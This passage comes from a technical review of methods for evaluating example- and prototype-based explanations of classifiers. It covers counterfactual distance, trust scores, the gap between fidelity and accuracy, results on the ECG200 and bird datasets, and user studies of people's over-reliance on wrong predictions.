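The nearest unlike neighbour is about three times as far away as the closest counterfactual, so its distance greatly overstates the change needed. Which of the two boundary points is closer depends on the distance measure. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies the definition of closeness as the main difference between these methods, some of which minimise the number of changed features and others the total change. A benchmark that scores distance therefore favours methods that minimise the same distance. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this criticism, noting that a similarity function tailored to the data is bound to score poorly on standard distance measures.

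*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for scoring counterfactuals beyond validity, which is whether the prediction changes. A program could easily satisfy validity by showing every approved applicant the same rejected applicant, Q, however little they had in common with Q.

Another approach is to measure how much a person would learn from the counterfactual. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) models what a person already knows about the classifier, adds the counterfactual, and checks whether the modelled person's predictions near the input move closer to the classifier's. A simpler test in the literature trains a k-NN classifier on only the input and its counterfactuals, then measures how well it classifies other inputs.

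A more distant example can score better on that simpler test. Suppose a reader sees the approved application at (1, 1) and one refused application, and assigns new cases to whichever is nearer. When only the second feature changes, the real boundary is at 1.75. A reader who sees Q puts the boundary at 2, an error of 0.25. A reader who sees the closest counterfactual, just past (0.7, 1.6), puts it at about 1.38, an error of about 0.37. The closest counterfactual is more exact, but the reader needs to know that it lies on the boundary.

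A single counterfactual may also leave out equally close alternatives. Suppose a lender requires a clean repayment record and either a job or savings. An applicant with none of these needs two changes to be approved, and a counterfactual that shows only a clean record and a job wrongly suggests that the job is necessary. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes an explanation that covers all the closest inputs with a different prediction, although computing it requires listing every smallest set of changes. An evaluator could count how many equally close alternatives an explanation leaves out.

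### Comparing the distances to two classes

A neighbour's distance means little without the distance to the nearest competitor. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, combine the two in the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the nearest case of the predicted class is at distance 2, and the explanation shows only this case. If the nearest case of any other class is at distance 2.2, the trust score is 2.2/2 = 1.1. If it is at distance 6, the score is 6/2 = 3. The user sees the same neighbour both times, but the first decision was nearly a tie. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

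Before measuring the distances, the program can remove outliers by discarding a chosen share of each class, starting with the cases farthest from their k-th nearest case in the same class. Without this step, one mislabelled case at distance 0.5 would reduce the second score from 3 to 0.25. After filtering, the display should also use only the remaining cases, or it may show a neighbour that was not used to compute the score.

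The trust score is a ratio, so it does not depend on the units of the latent space, whereas ProtoScore's average distance does. The choice of space still matters: Jiang and colleagues found that later layers of a network generally gave better results than earlier ones, and that the score worked less well with high-dimensional features.

The trust score evaluates the prediction more than the explanation. Under certain assumptions about the data, Jiang and colleagues prove that a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. This does not guarantee that the score can predict errors, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. A score computed from distances between raw inputs uses nothing from the model except the predicted label. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) also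 uses the model's output for every class, which it combines with the input's similarity to several neighbours from each class.

A ratio can also fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. Distances of 60 and 20 give a trust score of 3, just as 6 and 2 do, but the first input may be unlike anything in the training data. An explanation that shows the nearest case from each class, with both distances, lets the user see how close the decision was and how similar each case is to the input.

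## Reading explanation scores beside classification accuracy

Developers often publish explanation scores next to a classifier's accuracy, but a high value for one does not support the other. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with the true labels, while fidelity compares the examples shown with the predictions. An explanation can therefore closely match the predictions of an inaccurate model, or point to the correct label when the model predicts the wrong one.

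### Agreeing with the model and agreeing with the label

An example-based explanation points to the class of the example it shows. Let A be the model's accuracy, F the fidelity, and E the explanation's label accuracy, meaning the share of inputs for which the example shown belongs to the input's true class.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, so A = 0.90, and the example's class matches the prediction on 950, so F = 0.95. That leaves 50 disagreements. If all 50 fall on inputs that the model classified correctly, the explanation points to the wrong class there and also repeats the model's 100 errors, so E = 0.85. If all 50 fall on inputs that the model got wrong, and the example comes from the true class each time, E = 0.95. In general,

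A + F − 1 ≤ E ≤ 1 − |A − F|.

The lower limit is the model's accuracy minus the share of disagreements, 1 − F, or zero if the result is negative. At the upper limit, each disagreement corrects one of the model's errors until none remain. If there are more disagreements than errors, the surplus, A − F, must replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

The table shows four invented explanation methods for the same two-class model.

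| Explanation method | Agrees on the 900 right decisions | Agrees on the 100 wrong decisions | Fidelity | Own label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees only where the model is right | 850 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Disagrees equally often everywhere | 855 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Disagrees only where the model is wrong | 900 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always shows the true class | 900 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

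The method in the last row doesn't use the model, yet its fidelity is 0.90, the same as the model's accuracy. So for a model that is 90% accurate, a fidelity of 0.90 is no evidence that the explanation follows the model rather than the labels. Evaluators should also report the number of wrong decisions on which the explanation agrees with the model, because this distinguishes the two cases. With only 100 wrong decisions, the estimated agreement rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if the true rate is 50%.

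A correct explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong, because one that matched the true label would look better but hide the error. Explanations of wrong predictions also tend to need more prototypes to be sufficient, so testing only correct predictions leaves out the harder cases.

The same problem affects tests on synthetic data, where the evaluator knows the true prototypes and measures how close the learned prototypes are to them. Monke and colleagues point out that a model that has not learned the data well can score low on such a test even when its explanations match its reasoning. This is one reason they used fidelity in ProtoScore.

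### Perfect scores from models that hardly classify

ProtoScore lists a validation loss beside its scores. The table gives the results for ECG200, which contains 133 normal and 67 abnormal heartbeats. It also includes the classifier's own loss, taken from the paper's appendix.

| Method | Validation loss | Classifier loss | Fidelity | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
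| MAP | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| MAP | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| MAP | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| MAP | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| MSP | 1.04 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| MSP | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| MSP | 0.36 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| MSP | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| MSP | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The MAP models became better at reconstructing heartbeats, with no sign that they became better at classifying them. Monke and colleagues interpret the models' falling validation loss as a gain in predictive accuracy. (Elsewhere they describe this loss as increasing, but their table shows it falling.) However, the validation loss is a mean squared error, and it closely follows the loss of the autoencoder, which reconstructs each recording. The autoencoder's loss falls from 1.52 to 0.29, while the classifier's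 loss is 0.57 in all five models.

Better reconstruction is enough to explain the rise in fidelity from 0.69 to 0.88, since a clearer decoded prototype is less likely to be assigned to the wrong class. The fall in contrast from 0.43 to 0.30 is not evidence of a change in decisions either.

For MSP, the model with the highest validation loss has perfect fidelity and stability. Its classifier loss of 0.64 suggests that it learned only how common each class is. Such a classifier would give every recording a 66.5% probability of being normal, and its cross-entropy loss would be −(0.665 ln 0.665 + 0.335 ln 0.335) = 0.64. It would label every input normal, so its fidelity would be 1.00 however poor the prototypes were. The other two MSP models with perfect fidelity have even higher classifier losses, although overconfident errors can also raise a loss.

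The same match appears on Wafer, the chip-manufacturing dataset, which makes coincidence less likely. The MSP model trained on Wafer for one epoch also scores 1.00 on fidelity and stability. Abnormal wafers make up 10.7% of the training data and 12.1% of the test data. A classifier that had learned only these shares would have a loss of 0.34 to 0.37, and the model's classifier loss is 0.37.

Reporting accuracy would help to expose a model that always answers "normal" on ECG200, where that answer is right about two times in three. It would help less on Wafer, where the same answer is right 88% of the time. A developer could publish 88% accuracy, perfect fidelity and perfect stability for a model that ignores its input. Comparing accuracy with the share of the largest class exposes the problem, and so does measuring accuracy separately for each class.

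An accurate classifier can also have a low fidelity score. On SAWSINE, a dataset of simulated machine signals with two equally large classes, three MSP models have classifier losses that round to 0.00 and fidelity scores of 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50. If the classifier is almost always right, the limits above imply that the explanation's own label accuracy is about 0.50 for two of these models, so the decoded prototype belongs to the wrong class for about half the signals. This would happen if the decoder turned every prototype into a signal of the same class.

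High accuracy does not guarantee useful prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that prototypes can be made uninformative while the classifier remains accurate.

### Accuracy and compactness in image networks

QuanProto's results include classification accuracy. Schlinge and colleagues trained each network four times on different splits of the training data, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on separate test images.

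| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet after pruning | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2% ± 1.3 | 69.1% ± 1.8 | 67.3% ± 0.2 | 74.0% ± 0.6 |
| Cars | 82.6% ± 1.1 | 81.8% ± 0.6 | 83.3% ± 0.6 | 85.8% ± 0.3 |
| Ten kinds of animal | 90.0% ± 1.3 | 90.2% ± 1.2 | 89.9% ± 0.9 | 91.4% ± 0.3 |

PIP-Net is the most accurate on all three, and also on a fourth dataset where the networks list an animal's visible attributes. On the birds it also has the fewest active prototypes per photograph. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net's design makes decisions easier to interpret without giving up accuracy.

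That holds for the birds if "compact" refers to a single photograph, but ProtoPool uses far fewer prototypes over the whole dataset. For the ten kinds of animal, PIP-Net is again the most accurate but has the most active prototypes per photograph, 71 compared with ProtoPool's 3.

The accuracy ranking also depends on the training setup. Schlinge and colleagues gave every network a 7 by 7 grid, including PIP-Net, which originally used 28 by 28, and halved the length of ProtoPNet's vectors to 128 numbers. They report that these and other changes left all three networks about 5 to 10% below their published accuracies on the birds and cars. Soria and colleagues found ProtoPNet slightly more accurate on birds than PIP-Net.

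Part of the gap between papers may come from how researchers choose which model to report. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, kept the version of each network that did best on the test images, which tends to inflate the result. Schlinge and colleagues chose theirs using separate validation images.

Pruning tests more directly whether explanations can improve without reducing accuracy, because it changes the prototypes of an already trained network, aiming to remove those that show background. On the bird dataset, it removed 108 of 2,000 prototypes on average, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Schlinge and colleagues infer that prototypes without a clear link to one class still affect ProtoPNet's decisions.

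The drop is too small to support that conclusion on its own. If the two averages came from independent runs, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.1 points, as large as the drop. The pruned networks are edited copies of the originals, so the change within each of the four pairs would be much more informative than the two averages. Accuracy on the ten kinds of animal rose slightly after pruning.

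Pruning also probably did not remove the intended prototypes, since the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. If a network relies on the background, deleting the prototypes that show it changes the model but does not make the original explanation more correct.

### Training for stability at the expense of accuracy

The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from training against deliberately misleading noise. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet this way to make it harder to move a prototype's match to another part of the photograph. The last column of the table shows accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified photographs on which the search for misleading noise failed.

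| Encoder and training | Accuracy | Search succeeds | Correct and resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, against noise | 56.3% | 34.0% | 37% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% | 6% |
| ResNet-34, against noise | 58.8% | 27.0% | 43% |

The retrained networks lose about 20 points of accuracy, a large loss, but they give far more photographs both a correct prediction and matches that resist the search. Which network is better depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the images. The comparison may overstate the retrained networks' advantage, because the search ran only on photographs that each network classified correctly, and a less accurate network probably gets mainly the easy ones right. Running the search only on photographs that both networks classify correctly would remove this difference in difficulty.

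Nauta and Seifert write that adversarial training and data augmentation both improved stability in these experiments but lowered accuracy. The figures support this only for adversarial training, which protects against worst-case disturbances and lowered accuracy substantially. Data augmentation had little effect on accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, accuracy on uncompressed photographs went from 75.8% to 76.3% with ResNet-18, from 79.6% to 77.7% with ResNet-34 and from 76.4% to 76.3% with VGG-19.

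A milder way to train for stability is to limit how much the encoder amplifies small input changes. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add noise to each training image and penalise the encoder if the latent vector moves further than a set multiple of the change to the image. If this limit held for all inputs, a margin in latent space would guarantee stability under small enough changes to the image.

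They then fix the encoder and classify each image by its nearest prototype. The table compares their prototype classifiers with and without the penalty. Distortion is the average size of the smallest change a search program needed to alter the label, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with penalty | Distortion, standard | Distortion, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
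| Handwritten digits | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette (ten classes of photograph) | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On the digits, accuracy and robustness improved. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with no gain in distortion, although the penalty helped against two other attacks. On Imagenette, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, which Khan and colleagues attribute to slower learning under the penalty. Every network trained for 50 epochs, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

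The limit was also only a target, and on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled image pairs exceeded it. The average stretch was 0.081 against an intended limit of 0.032, so these networks have no such guarantee.

These experiments measure the stability of decisions. Each class has a single prototype, so the nearest prototype changes exactly when the decision does. The result therefore also applies to an explanation that shows only the nearest prototype, but it would not if each class had several prototypes.

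The accuracy losses came from requiring stability. Using prototypes had little effect on accuracy by itself. With the same standard encoder, the prototype classifier reached 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary linear layer reached 79.0%.

### Designs that improve accuracy and explanations together

Some apparent trade-offs may reflect poor tuning. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built ProtoPNeXt, a framework for combining and comparing the components of part-prototype networks. They took the original ProtoPNet, replaced distance with an angle-based similarity, and chose the training settings by automated search. These two changes were enough to set a new accuracy record for part-prototype networks on the bird photographs. When a newer design is more or less accurate than ProtoPNet, the difference may therefore come from how well each was tuned rather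 than from the design.

Record accuracy does not show that a classifier's explanations improved. Kim, Barnett and Rudin come closer to testing both accuracy and explanations in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. They found that angle-based similarity made ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings, with accuracy and sparsity competitive with the best networks on many datasets. The same change raised accuracy in five designs. Sparsity affects how many prototypes a user has to consider, but it does not show whether the highlighted regions are right. On that point, the masking method from Sacha and colleagues made ProtoPNet's boxes much steadier, while accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed.

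In *Diverse by Design* (September 2026), Lin and Wright address a different fault: several prototypes of one class often show the same body part. In one of their examples, six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species show nearly the same wing pattern. Their network, DAPL, divides the encoder's output among ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the image in its own way. It compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of a different head. An optional penalty discourages matches outside the bird.

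They propose two scores based on outlines of body parts. A prototype counts as showing a part if its highlighted region covers more than 20% of that part. Precision is the share of prototypes that show at least one part, and recall is the share of parts that at least one prototype shows. Then

Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If eight of ten prototypes show a part and together they show six of 15 parts, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.40 and coverage is 0.53. The second score is

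Diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2.

Redundancy is the overlap between the regions of prototypes that show the same part, measured as intersection over union. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes per part, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every part has the same number. With four parts, it is 0.75 when all the prototypes show the same part. A redundancy of 0.50 and an imbalance of 0.70 give a diversity of 0.40.

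| Network | Accuracy on birds | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL, 32 numbers per head | 81.0% | 0.514 | 0.221 |
| DAPL, 16 numbers per head | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL, 8 numbers per head | 80.2% | 0.580 | 0.302 |
| DAPL, 16 numbers, background penalty | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

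DAPL with the background penalty beats ProtoPNet on all three measures, by 5.6 points in accuracy and by wide margins on the other two. This is good evidence that more varied prototypes need not reduce accuracy. The penalty changed accuracy by 0.1 points, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs. Lin and Wright found that some background helps, since accuracy fell when they penalised even slight activity outside the bird.

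Neither score uses the classifier's weights, so a prototype can raise both without affecting any decision. Highlighting too much can also raise both scores. If every prototype's region were the whole photograph, each prototype would show every part, so coverage would be 1.00. Redundancy would be 1 and imbalance 0, giving a diversity of 0.50. Both scores would be higher than those of every network in the table, although the user would learn nothing from the explanation. As with the tests of highlighted boxes, reports should give the average size of the regions beside the result.

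Results from the three DAPL networks without the penalty suggest why researchers disagree about whether accuracy trades off against explanation scores. Going from 32 to 16 numbers per head improved accuracy, coverage and diversity together. Going from 16 to 8 raised diversity further but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Each setting has only one published result, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. A network with room for improvement can gain in both accuracy and explanation scores, and a trade-off appears when a developer pushes one property beyond that point, for example by training against worst-case noise.

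## Testing whether people can tell right decisions from wrong ones

A program can compute fidelity, stability and contrast, but only an experiment with people can show whether users notice a model's errors or see the resemblance that the network scored. Users' approval of an explanation is evidence that it is plausible, not that it is correct.

### Four tasks and what a visible label does to them

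Researchers mostly use four tasks. Showing participants the class label can invalidate the results of any of them, because participants may answer from the label and ignore the explanation.

| Task | What a high result shows | How a label spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation: predict the model's output from the input and the explanation | The explanation conveys the output | The participant reads off the answer |
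| Counterfactual simulation: see one output, then predict the output for a changed input | The participant has learned what the model responds to | The old label is a good guess if few outputs change |
| Judging correctness: accept or reject the model's output | People can catch errors | Anyone who knows the classes can compare the label with the photograph |
| Rating similarity: say how alike a prototype and its matched patch are | People see the resemblance that the network scored | Raters expect two patches of the same species to look alike |

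In forward simulation, five neighbours captioned "Caspian tern" reveal the classifier's prediction. To avoid this, the evaluator can hide the class names, or show explanations for some inputs and test people on others. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list three earlier studies that used the same inputs for the explanations and the test.

In counterfactual simulation, participants need to know the model's output for the original input, so they can simply repeat it as their prediction for the changed input. If the changes flip only 20 of 100 outputs, someone who always does this scores 80%. The evaluator should therefore choose changed inputs so that about half the outputs flip.

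If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who accepts every output as correct scores 90% at judging correctness. Most researchers show roughly equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces that score to about 50%. It is still best to report both the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. A low share of wrong outputs rejected is a sign of over-reliance, or accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

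### How often people believed wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and also covers two heat-map methods, GradCAM and BagNet. The final version describes 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that few participants would recognise.

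In the agreement task, each participant saw ten photographs, five of which the network had classified correctly. Each photograph came with one explanation, and participants rated their confidence in the prediction on a four-point scale. The table shows the results for birds from *HIVE*, with the upper two ratings counted as belief in the prediction.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference, in points |
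|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Someone who believed every prediction, or decided by tossing a coin, would have a difference of 0 on average. ProtoTree's users did barely better. ProtoPNet's users did best, but they still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

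Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They may be right, but the study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may tend to answer "correct" whatever they see, so the figures don't show how much the explanations contributed to participants' belief that the predictions were correct.

One comparison, in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, isolates the effect of adding examples. Some participants saw three photographs of the predicted species beside the heat map. For GradCAM on birds, the photographs mostly helped people agree with the network when it was right. Acceptance of correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while rejection of wrong ones rose only from 32.8% to 36.8%.

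In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four classes and chose the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. For these two networks, the task used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the results can't show whether people would notice an error. They give a rough idea of how well people can predict the network's output (forward simulation), since the correct class was always the network's prediction.

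Only the heat-map groups had to name the network's prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they named it correctly for 43% to 48% of right predictions and 33% to 36% of wrong ones. Nauta and Seifert attribute some of these figures to ProtoTree, but the final results don't include this test for either prototype network.

Kim and colleagues also greatly simplified the ProtoPNet explanations, removing the heat maps, similarity scores, weights and class totals, and shuffling the prototypes. The 54.5% therefore measures how well people did with ten pairs of pictures and no numbers.

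Participants seem to have understood the principle, since they tended to choose the class whose prototypes they had rated most similar to the photograph. Chosen classes had an average rating of 2.9 out of 4, and the others about 2. But participants judged similarity differently from the network. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06.

For ProtoPNet, the evidence of a gap is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither of them significant. A negative correlation here indicates agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. The published p-values fit a calculation on only ten points, probably one for each rank. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant, so a value of −0.52 is compatible with fairly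 good agreement.

### Predicting a decision from numbered prototypes

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) raises several objections to this design. The study covered only two prototype networks, and tested those on only one dataset. It used graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. It showed each prototype as a rectangle instead of a heat map. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activations, although the network uses all the prototypes' activations to decide.

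The objection about activations is the strongest. Hiding them makes sense when people are rating similarity, because the numbers would influence the ratings, but not when people are trying to work out a decision. The objection about graded ratings matters less for the agreement task, where Kim and colleagues reduced the four grades to yes or no.

Davoodi and colleagues ran three experiments, also on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the area where the heat map exceeded 70% instead of drawing a rectangle. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers used hidden check questions to detect careless answers.

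In the first experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the better one. In one version, they could also answer "both" or "none". The second experiment did the same with pairs, each made up of a prototype and its matched patch. In the third, participants saw the ten most activated prototypes for a photograph and guessed the network's prediction. The table gives the share of prototypes and matches that people accepted when they could answer "both" or "none", and the share of predictions they guessed correctly. SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet trained to make prototypes narrower and more distinct.

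| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted as similar | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted fewer than half of each network's matches. Without the "both" and "none" options, they preferred TesNet's matches 71.9% of the time, even though they found only 43.0% of them similar. A preference test can therefore show which network is better without showing whether any of them is good.

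The high scores for the prototypes themselves also don't necessarily show that the prototypes help people tell species apart. The instructions asked participants to imagine someone saying "this is an image of a bird" because of the marked part. A clear picture of a wing is a good reason to say that, even if hundreds of species have the same wing.

Davoodi and colleagues noticed that matches can look wrong in an accurate network because a patch only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others. With just seven prototypes, one per class, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs, although the matched patches looked very unlike the prototypes.

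The guessing results, up to 96.0%, are far higher than those from *HIVE*, but each prototype came with a number standing for its class. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 17 and three carry 42, with similar activations, a participant can answer 17 without looking at the pictures. The instructions also pointed participants to the numbers and explained that the network decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The result shows that people can follow the voting rule. Showing that the pictures helped would require a second group with the pictures blanked out.

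ProtoPool's low score fits this reading, since it has no single class for each prototype and the display gave three numbers instead of one.

The experiment also used only photographs for which the network's decision stayed the same when only the top ten prototypes were kept. On bird photographs, this is true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes preserves only 39%. The 48.8% score therefore comes from the photographs where the displayed prototypes came closest to being enough to determine the decision. Evaluators who repeat the test should report the share of photographs that pass this filter alongside the score.

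### Neighbours that make wrong answers convincing

Experiments with whole-image neighbours test over-reliance more directly, because participants have to accept or reject the model's label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 non-experts judged the labels of a ResNet-34 network. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and one group also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, selected post hoc.

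On ImageNet, participants averaged 76.1% accuracy when shown neighbours and 72.4% when shown only the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, showing neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The results may differ because of what participants already knew. Most people can check the label "toaster" against a photograph without help, but they have to rely on the examples to check a rare breed.

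The dog results are poor in either case. The network had misclassified two thirds of the images in the pool, and half of those had been deliberately altered to fool it. If participants saw the three kinds of image equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%.

A later experiment used neighbours that do determine the decision. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared an ordinary network with a k-NN classifier and two new classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. These two reorder the 50 nearest images by their five best-matching pairs of patches, then classify by a vote among the top 20. The user sees five neighbours from the winning class with the matching patches marked. For each method, about 60 people judged whether the labels given to bird images were right, and half of the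 labels were wrong.

| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Five k-NN neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

The 96.3% and 50.3% follow from the other published rates. People who saw k-NN neighbours accepted almost all of the classifier's decisions and caught a third of its errors, fewer than people who saw no explanation. The classifier had used these neighbours to decide, so an explanation that is correct by design can still increase over-reliance.

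Everyone, including the group without explanations, saw six representative photographs of the predicted species before each question. A k-NN search picks the photographs of that species that look most like the input, and these are the most likely to make a wrong prediction look right. A typical photograph may make a mismatch easier to see.

However, each group judged a different classifier, so some of the difference could be because k-NN's errors were harder to spot. In a cleaner comparison, people saw the CHM-Corr neighbours without the marked patches. Average accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%, so the marks helped. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%.

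Users in this experiment accepted 81.5% of all bird labels and 66.8% of the wrong ones. A follow-up paper citing the experiment mistakenly gives 81.5% as the figure for wrong labels.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, shows users the nearest image from each of the five most probable species instead of five images of the predicted species. The researchers recruited 60 non-experts at their own institution and gave each 30 photographs to judge.

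When people saw neighbours from only the predicted species, they accepted 91.0% of correct labels and rejected 22.3% of wrong ones. When they saw neighbours from five species, they accepted 79.8% and rejected 49.3%. They rejected more wrong labels because they could see that other species looked just as similar. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%.

Half of the 600 test images were deliberately chosen because the classifier mislabelled them, but it normally labels 88.6% of images correctly. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 ordinary photographs, about 886 of which the classifier would label correctly.

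| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours of the predicted species | 806 | 25 | 831 |
| One neighbour from each of five species | 707 | 56 | 763 |
| Nobody checks, every label accepted | 886 | 0 | 886 |

At this accuracy, the better display leads to fewer correct judgements than the other, and both lead to fewer than accepting every label would. With the contrasting neighbours, people catch 31 more errors but also reject 99 more correct labels. That trade is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as harmful as a needless rejection, as it might be in medicine. These figures are estimates, because people might become less suspicious if errors were rare. The ranking of the two displays reverses once the classifier is wrong on more than about 29% of images.

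One way to reduce the burden is to accept the AI's most confident predictions automatically and have people check only the rest. In the 2022 experiment, this changed accuracy by −0.7 to +0.8 points on birds and raised it by 1.3 to 2.5 points on ImageNet, compared with the AI alone.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested whether people do better when they can control the explanation. Its 24 participants, who had varied technical and bird expertise, used interactive heat maps, concepts and prototypes to identify birds. Interactivity helped them find relevant information quickly and explore the model further, but it also created new difficulties. The researchers therefore recommend carefully chosen default views and a limited range of outputs. A feeling of control is a poor substitute for a measured error-detection rate. In the *HIVE* studies, participants' ratings of their own understanding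 fell from 3.8 out of 5 after the task to 3.5 once they learned how they had done.

### Learning to predict a model of text or income

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment so that the label would not reveal the answer. They tested five kinds of explanation on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One kind came from a nearest-prototype classifier, which showed the user the matching prototype, the class score and up to six features that mattered for the match.

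In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. The change between the two rounds measured what the explanations added. Because the explanations never concerned the test inputs, participants could not copy a label from them. The test inputs were balanced between right and wrong outputs, which stopped people from succeeding by guessing the true answer. Participants had to answer every question, so they could not skip inputs that an explanation didn't cover.

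The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, their accuracy was 2.6 points lower with prototypes, with a margin of error of 9.6. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited version of an input they had just seen explained. Prototypes raised their accuracy on this test by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6. The average baseline for the counterfactual test was 63.1%.

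Seeing which prototype an input matched, and why, could well help people with small edits to that input without teaching them much about new inputs. Nauta and Seifert call the counterfactual result promising for part-prototype networks, but it is fragile. Its p-value of 0.032 is the only one below 0.05 among ten comparisons of five methods on two tests. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 40%. The prototypes also represented whole reviews or whole people, so the finding may not apply to prototypes that are image patches of birds.

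Participants' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Asking users whether they like an explanation therefore cannot replace any of the four tasks.

### Automated scores against human performance

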